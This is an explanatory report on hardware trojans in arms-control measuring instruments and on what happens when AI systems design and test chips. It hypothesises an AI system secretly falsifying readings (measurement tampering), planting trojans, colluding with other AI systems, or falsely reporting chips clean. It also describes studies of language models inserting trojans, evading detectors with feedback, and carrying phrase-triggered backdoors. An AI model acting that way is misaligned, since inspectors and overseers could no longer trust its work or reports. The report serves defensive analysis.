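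Separating the sensor module from the processor makes some attacks harder. If the analog circuits are on their own chip, with no test bus connecting them to the processor, Elshamy and colleagues' trojan cannot reach them. A trojan in the sensor module also cannot use information held only by the processor, such as the date or whether the instrument is in a test mode. The connection between the two modules gives the inspector a place to measure. Before the instrument goes near a warhead, the inspector can measure the sensor's output with a voltmeter brought from home, then feed known voltages into the processor and check the display. These checks would still miss a trojan in the sensor module that stays inactive until it receives a cue.

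## When AI systems design and make the instruments

Every defence described so far relies on an honest party, such as a cleared engineer, a second foundry or an inspector with a microscope. AI systems now do some chip design, but people still approve the results. In a harder but so far hypothetical case, a single AI system designs, makes and tests the instrument, so the inspector may have no honest party to rely on.

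### What AI systems do in chip design in 2026

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate chip design software. All three now sell or demonstrate AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps. An agent working on the radiation monitor's chip might write the code for the pulse counter, run a simulation, read the error report, correct the code and simulate again.

Synopsys announced a particularly broad set of agents in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, they cover verification, layout, analog circuits and mask preparation. Synopsys has more than 50 customer projects under way and plans to release the agents generally by the end of 2026. Its manufacturing agent simulates production and prepares mask data, but the published description does not include running a factory's machines.

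Early results are modest. Fujitsu reports a productivity gain of 10 to 30% in writing design code, according to the Finnish trade publication ETN's *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi*. Intel has tried an agent for debugging, and MediaTek one for analog and mixed analog-digital circuits. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) notes that all the claimed speedups come from the vendors or their customers, who often measure different things.

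The companies also grade their own agents' autonomy. Cadence's top grade, Level 5, is for agents that take a design from specification to verification "with minimal human intervention". Cadence claimed this level in June, but one of its executives described the demonstration as "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and placed most of the company's agent technology at Level 4.

People still decide what a chip is for and how its main parts fit together. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* makes this point while reporting Architect Labs' claim that AI developed one of the company's chips almost entirely. People also control approvals. Synopsys leaves its checkpoints to human engineers. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* describes agents from the start-up Tymeline that follow up with late suppliers and propose new schedules but cannot release a design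 for manufacture.

A signature offers little protection if the person signing cannot check a layout with a million cells. The older simulation and checking software that the agents' work has to pass through may be a better safeguard, because it applies fixed rules and does not rely on an agent's account of its own work. But this software mainly tests whether a design does what its specification requires, so a dormant trojan could still pass.

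Ordinary mistakes also remain common. WFTV cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 5% of respondents said their first manufactured chips had worked as intended, down from 14.4% in 2024. The scientist who leads the survey warned against blaming a single cause. When accidental flaws are this common, engineers could easily mistake a deliberate flaw for an accident.

### Language models that insert trojans

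*Unleashing GHOST* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which three general-purpose language models wrote trojans for a memory, an encryption circuit and a serial port. Later studies used stronger models and larger designs.

*CITADEL* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on five hardware designs, including a small processor. A person chose the type of weakness and the signal to attack, and the model rewrote the surrounding code to insert a trojan. All 15 trojans passed through the design software, stayed dormant during 100,000 random tests and worked when the researchers triggered them.

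The paper also claims that these trojans evade existing detectors, but it gives no results from running any. Its random tests were also rather lenient. The one trigger printed in the paper depends on 16 bits of data, so a random input would match about once in 65,536 tries. A million random encryptions, which a finished chip could perform in less than a second, should set it off about 15 times.

In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to put four types of trojan into each of four designs, 64 combinations in all, and tested the results with a detector. When the detector flagged a trojan, the model received the detector's scores and tried again, with up to four attempts in total. On the first attempt, 12.5% of the trojans evaded detection, and by the fourth, 36% had. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 went from 12.5% to 68.75%, while the other three models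 each finished at 25%. This large difference suggests that the averages are a poor guide to what a stronger model could do.

Sreekumar and colleagues treat the remaining 64% as the detection rate, but about 40% of the combinations failed because the model's code did not compile or did not preserve the original function. The detector therefore stopped less than a quarter of all the combinations.

Of 14 trojans made with Faruque and colleagues' method, the original detector found none and the improved version found seven. The paper's headline figure of 60% excludes one type of trojan, which subtly changes a circuit's results. This type was the hardest for the detector to distinguish from clean code, and it is probably the most important type for a measuring instrument.

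Some models refuse requests to insert trojans. Sreekumar and colleagues used the older GPT-4 because GPT-5 refused, yet *CITADEL* obtained all 15 of its trojans from GPT-5. Refusals may therefore hinder some attackers, but an inspector cannot rely on them.

Popryho and colleagues also used a language model to draft the triggers and payloads for their large test designs. People reviewed the drafts, and a small neural network helped choose where to insert the trojans. For a design with 2.2 million connections, the whole process took about 55 minutes. *LATENT* (Chaudhuri, Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty, 2025) extends the approach to analog circuits, such as the amplifiers in instruments. (It is unrelated to the test generator of the same name.) Its language model chooses which components to add and where, then revises its choices after feedback from a detector.

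All these experiments altered a design before manufacture, so they show that AI can do much of a dishonest designer's work. They are weaker evidence that AI can do a dishonest foundry's work, because none of the models had to work from a finished layout file. AI may become able to insert trojans at that stage too, since Perez and Pagliarini put them into finished layouts with a standard procedure for late changes, and ETN reports that Synopsys's layout agent can already handle such changes.

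### Models that carry a backdoor

An honest chip designer could also use a model that someone else has corrupted. Models learn to write design code from large collections of examples, many of them public, and an attacker can add examples that link a certain phrase to flawed code. The model then behaves normally unless a request contains the phrase.

In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested three such attacks on three small models with about 7 billion parameters each. The attacks succeeded 89% of the time on average. The flawed code contained an extra register that copied the circuit's input without affecting its output, so the code passed every functional test. A host in a treaty inspection would fear this kind of flaw because the instrument would measure correctly while exposing secret data to a side-channel attack.

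The researchers' defence assumes that attackers hide the phrase in words that do not affect the circuit's function. A small second model reduces a request such as "a security 8-bit synchronous counter" to "8-bit synchronous counter". The main model then predicts each piece of code from both versions of the request. Where the predictions differ sharply, the software favours the one from the shorter version. This lowered the attacks' success rate to 2.16% on one set of tasks and 1.39% on another.

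The defence would probably fail if the functional description itself were the trigger. Yang, Hu and colleagues think attackers will usually avoid such triggers, partly because they cannot predict what users will ask for. But an attacker interested only in radiation monitors might be able to predict this quite well.

The second model protects against an untrusted one only if it can be trusted too. Two engineers wrote its first 100 training examples, but GPT-4o produced thousands more and GPT-5 judged their quality, so the protection also depends on those two models.

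### One system in every role

Collusion is cooperation between attackers at different production steps. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) rate the threat it creates from 0 to 10. A trojan scores 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines blocks from different sources) all collude, 8 if the manufacturer is honest, and 6 if the designer is honest. The scores only rank the threats, so they do not show how much worse one is than another.

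Rekhi and colleagues consider a dishonest designer more dangerous than a dishonest manufacturer because the designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a rare trigger, while the manufacturer has to add hardware that an examiner might find. Dopant trojans are an exception, since a manufacturer can insert them without adding circuits. Still, Coleman's panel reached a similar ranking, rating tampering as more likely during design than during wafer fabrication.

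According to Rekhi and colleagues, collusion makes the threat worse because the attackers insert more trojans, which makes it more likely that at least one escapes detection. The information they share probably matters more. A designer could tell a colluding foundry which wire an A2 trojan should monitor, and a colluding tester could reveal the tests. The designer could also add the trojan to the layout file, so that the finished chip would match the file.

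Rekhi and colleagues leave the tester out of their scores and treat testing as a separate step that the buyer must secure. An AI system that designed, made and tested a chip would therefore be a greater threat than the case they score at 10. It would not need to collude, because it would already have all the information.

A simple calculation shows what the buyer would lose. Suppose the maker has a 1% chance of being dishonest, and so does the checker, independently. An honest checker finds 90% of trojans, and a dishonest one reports none. The chance that a trojan gets through is

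0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%. If one system does both jobs and has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance is 1%, about nine times as high. If an honest checker would find only 10% of trojans, the risk is about 0.9% with separate parties and 1% with one. Independence is therefore worth only as much as the check itself, and many of the checks in use today are weak.

### Tools that compromise what they build

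The people in charge could all be honest and still lose control through their tools. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how this can happen with a compiler, a program that turns source code written by people into instructions a computer can run.

Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling this version once, he could restore the original source code. The corrupted compiler would still insert both changes when it compiled the clean source, and the login program would remain corrupted "with no trace in source anywhere".

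He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code. He added that the same attack would work with other tools and would be harder to detect closer to the hardware. He expected a well-made flaw in microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor, to be "almost impossible to detect".

Chip designers depend on similar tools. Saravanan and colleagues' altered standard cells come close to a hardware version of Thompson's attack, because the chip contains a trojan even though the designer's code and the netlist are clean. Thompson's compiler could also pass the flaw on to later versions of itself. AI could create a similar loop, since AI models run on chips that AI helped design and then help design the next generation of chips. But a trojan would have to survive each redesign, which is much harder than surviving the recompiling of nearly the same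 source code.

An examiner can detect Thompson's attack with a second, independently written compiler. The examiner compiles the suspect compiler's clean source code with each compiler. The two resulting programs may differ in detail but should behave identically, so the examiner uses each to compile the same source code again. If neither original compiler is corrupt and the process has no random steps, the final programs will match exactly. If only one original compiler is corrupt, the final programs will differ. A chip designer could similarly run two synthesis tools and check that their netlists compute the same function. But the tools would need independent origins, and neither comparison would reveal a trojan inside a standard cell.

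### Why an AI system might falsify a reading

A person could get an AI system to plant a trojan by instructing it to or by corrupting its training. A system might also learn to falsify readings without anyone intending it. Suppose developers train a system to run a chemical plant and reward it whenever the emissions monitor stays below a limit. The training favours anything that lowers the reading, whether or not it lowers the emissions. AI safety researchers call this problem measurement tampering.

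An AI system assigned to reduce emissions may have to actually reduce them if it cannot affect the monitor. If it also designs the monitor, it might find it easier to use an amplifier that reads slightly low. The developers could not tell from the reading which it had done, since both produce the same number. Adding monitors would help only if the system had not designed those as well. People have rigged measuring devices before, including fuel pumps in California.

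An inspector therefore cannot rule out a false reading just because no person had a reason to cheat. This argument is about incentives and does not show how likely such tampering is.

### Whom each defence has to trust

An inspector worried about such a system would need to know which people and equipment each defence relies on, and whether the AI system could influence them.

| Defence | Whom or what the user must trust | What would keep it independent of the AI system |
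|---|---|---|
| Accredited maker | The maker's staff and the auditors | People who carry out the important steps and can check the files without the system's help |
| Electrical tests | The tester, the equipment and the source of the reference data | Older test equipment, and tests that a person chooses after manufacture |
| Imaging | The microscope, its software and the author of the layout file | A design that people have checked, and a microscope the system did not design or control |
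| Proof-checking | The verifier chip, its design software and its random numbers | A small verifier from an older factory, and random numbers from a physical source such as dice |
| Voting | Most of the makers, and the voter circuit | Makers that share no AI system, design tool or foundry, and a voter built from separate parts |
| Old electronics | The evidence of the parts' age, and whoever stored them | Parts that people have kept under seal since before AI systems designed chips |
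| Blind tests | Whoever chooses and conceals the tests | Lots drawn by hand, and a reference source that people calibrated with older instruments |

Accreditation seems the most vulnerable safeguard, because it relies almost entirely on trusting the maker. If an AI system ran the accredited factory, the remaining staff's security clearances would be weak evidence that the chips were free of trojans. Process records would also be weak evidence, since the system could write them.

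Imaging and electrical tests would remain useful if someone other than the AI system that made the chip ran them, but both usually need reference data. Popryho and colleagues note that many side-channel methods depend on golden chips (chips known to be free of trojans) or extensive calibration, and that many formal checks assume a trusted model of the design. An AI system that supplied the reference data could make the data match the altered chip. Blind tests need less information about the chip, since the inspector only has to know the right answer for each test.

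### AI systems that work for the inspector

AI can also help inspectors. Hasan and colleagues, for example, used a small language model to write tests that caused rare events in processors. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanLoC*, used one to analyse design code directly. They report an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1, which combines the share of trojans found with the share of alarms that are correct. Their system also scored up to 0.93 at identifying the individual lines of code that belonged to a trojan.

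These results are less impressive than they sound. GPT-4.1 made all the trojans, so the system was tested on only one model's work. About 80% of the examples contained a trojan, so a program that flagged every example would have scored about 0.89. Trojans would be much rarer in practice, so even a low false alarm rate could produce many more false alarms than correct ones.

In the *TrojanGYM* experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 evaded such a detector in only two of 16 cases on its first attempt, but in 11 after repeated feedback. This suggests that a detector would be more effective if the inspector kept it secret, denying an attacker that feedback. Keeping the detector secret would be difficult if the attacker were an AI system with access to the inspector's computers.

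An inspector can benefit from an AI system without trusting it completely when a person can check its findings, such as a suspicious line of code or a program that triggers a trojan. But if the system reports that a chip is clean, the inspector has to trust that report. AI inspectors could therefore expose more trojans, but a clean result is weak evidence unless the AI inspector is independent of the system that made the chip.

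### Whether separate AI systems would collude

An inspector could use one company's AI system to check a chip designed by another's. This is a form of voting, so how well it works depends on how independent the systems are. Models from different companies may learn from the same public design code, so one set of corrupted examples could affect several of them. They may also run on the same chips and use the same few design tools.

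The models in *TrojanGYM* failed in different places. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no working trojan for the encryption circuit, while Llama 3.3 produced three, two of which evaded the detector. This suggests that the models' abilities differ, but it does not suggest that one model would report a trojan made by another.

The inspector could test that by mixing designs with known trojans among the ones to be checked. As with blind tests of an instrument, this works only if the system cannot tell which trojans were planted. Taking them from several independent sources would make them harder to identify as plants.

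Even partial independence helps. On Rekhi and colleagues' scale, removing any one of the three colluding parties lowers the threat, and removing the designer lowers it most. If people can keep an AI system out of only part of the process, design is therefore a good candidate, along with the final tests.

### Keeping old factories and old instruments

People could also avoid the problem by keeping equipment that no AI system designed. Kütt and Glaser's argument for the 6502 processor applies almost unchanged, because a chip from the 1970s cannot contain a trojan planted by an AI system that did not yet exist.

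Old chips are also simple enough for a person to examine by eye. At one second per transistor, a person could look at all 4,237 transistors of a 6502 in about 71 minutes. At one second per cell, the 28 nm chip in Puschner and colleagues' study would take 51 eight-hour days, and a 100 mm² chip of the same density would take about 20 years. The 6502's features are about 8 micrometres wide, large enough to see in an ordinary optical microscope. The examiner would therefore not need a digital image that software could alter, but could still miss a change in doping.

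It is hard to prove that an old part is old. If the only records of its age are on computers that the AI system can reach, the system could change those records. People would have to set parts aside and seal them in advance. They would also need old converters, amplifiers and test equipment.

An old chip factory would solve the supply problem only if its engineers also used old methods. A 350 nm factory whose engineers let an AI agent prepare the masks would no longer be independent of the AI. This approach suits simple instruments, such as radiation monitors, much better than electron microscopes or other equipment that needs modern computing power.

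### Limits that bind any designer

An AI system might design better trojans than people can, but they would still take up space, need energy and leave a physical difference. These limits still allow an attacker a lot of freedom on modern chips, as A2 showed.

Hiding a trojan is much harder on old chips. A2's trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres on a 65 nm chip. Scaled in proportion to the 6502's 8-micrometre features, it would measure about 0.8 by 0.25 mm and cover more than 1% of the chip. This is a rough estimate, since capacitors and leakage do not scale in proportion to feature size, but a person with a microscope could hardly miss an addition that large.

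In Wahby and colleagues' system, a mathematical bound limits the chance that the verifier accepts a false proof, however intelligent the prover is. The bound holds as long as the verifier is honest and its random numbers are unpredictable. But an AI system that controlled the sensor could supply false inputs and then correctly prove that it had processed them as agreed.

### Measuring AI systems themselves

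The same problems would arise if governments agreed to limit AI. Suppose two countries limited the computation used to train a model and verified compliance with counters built into the chips in each other's data centres. The host would own the chips and might have made them, so the inspector would have the same doubts as with a radiation detector at a warhead site. The host would worry that the counters could leak its secrets or switch its chips off, much as China's regulator worried about Nvidia's H20. If AI systems had designed the chips, both sides might also have to ask whether those systems had altered the counters.

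Random selection could help, as it does with warhead instruments, but examiners would still need the ability to find a trojan in a modern chip and a trojan-free design to compare the chip with.

Measurements from outside the chips would be easier to trust. If each chip draws one kilowatt, 10,000 of them need 10 megawatts, plus more for cooling. An inspector could measure the supply with a simple meter of an old design, and no trojan in the chips could remove the heat they produce. If the inspector knew how efficient the chips were and had found every power source, the reading would set an upper limit on how much computation took place. The inspector would still need evidence from inside the data centre to learn whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.
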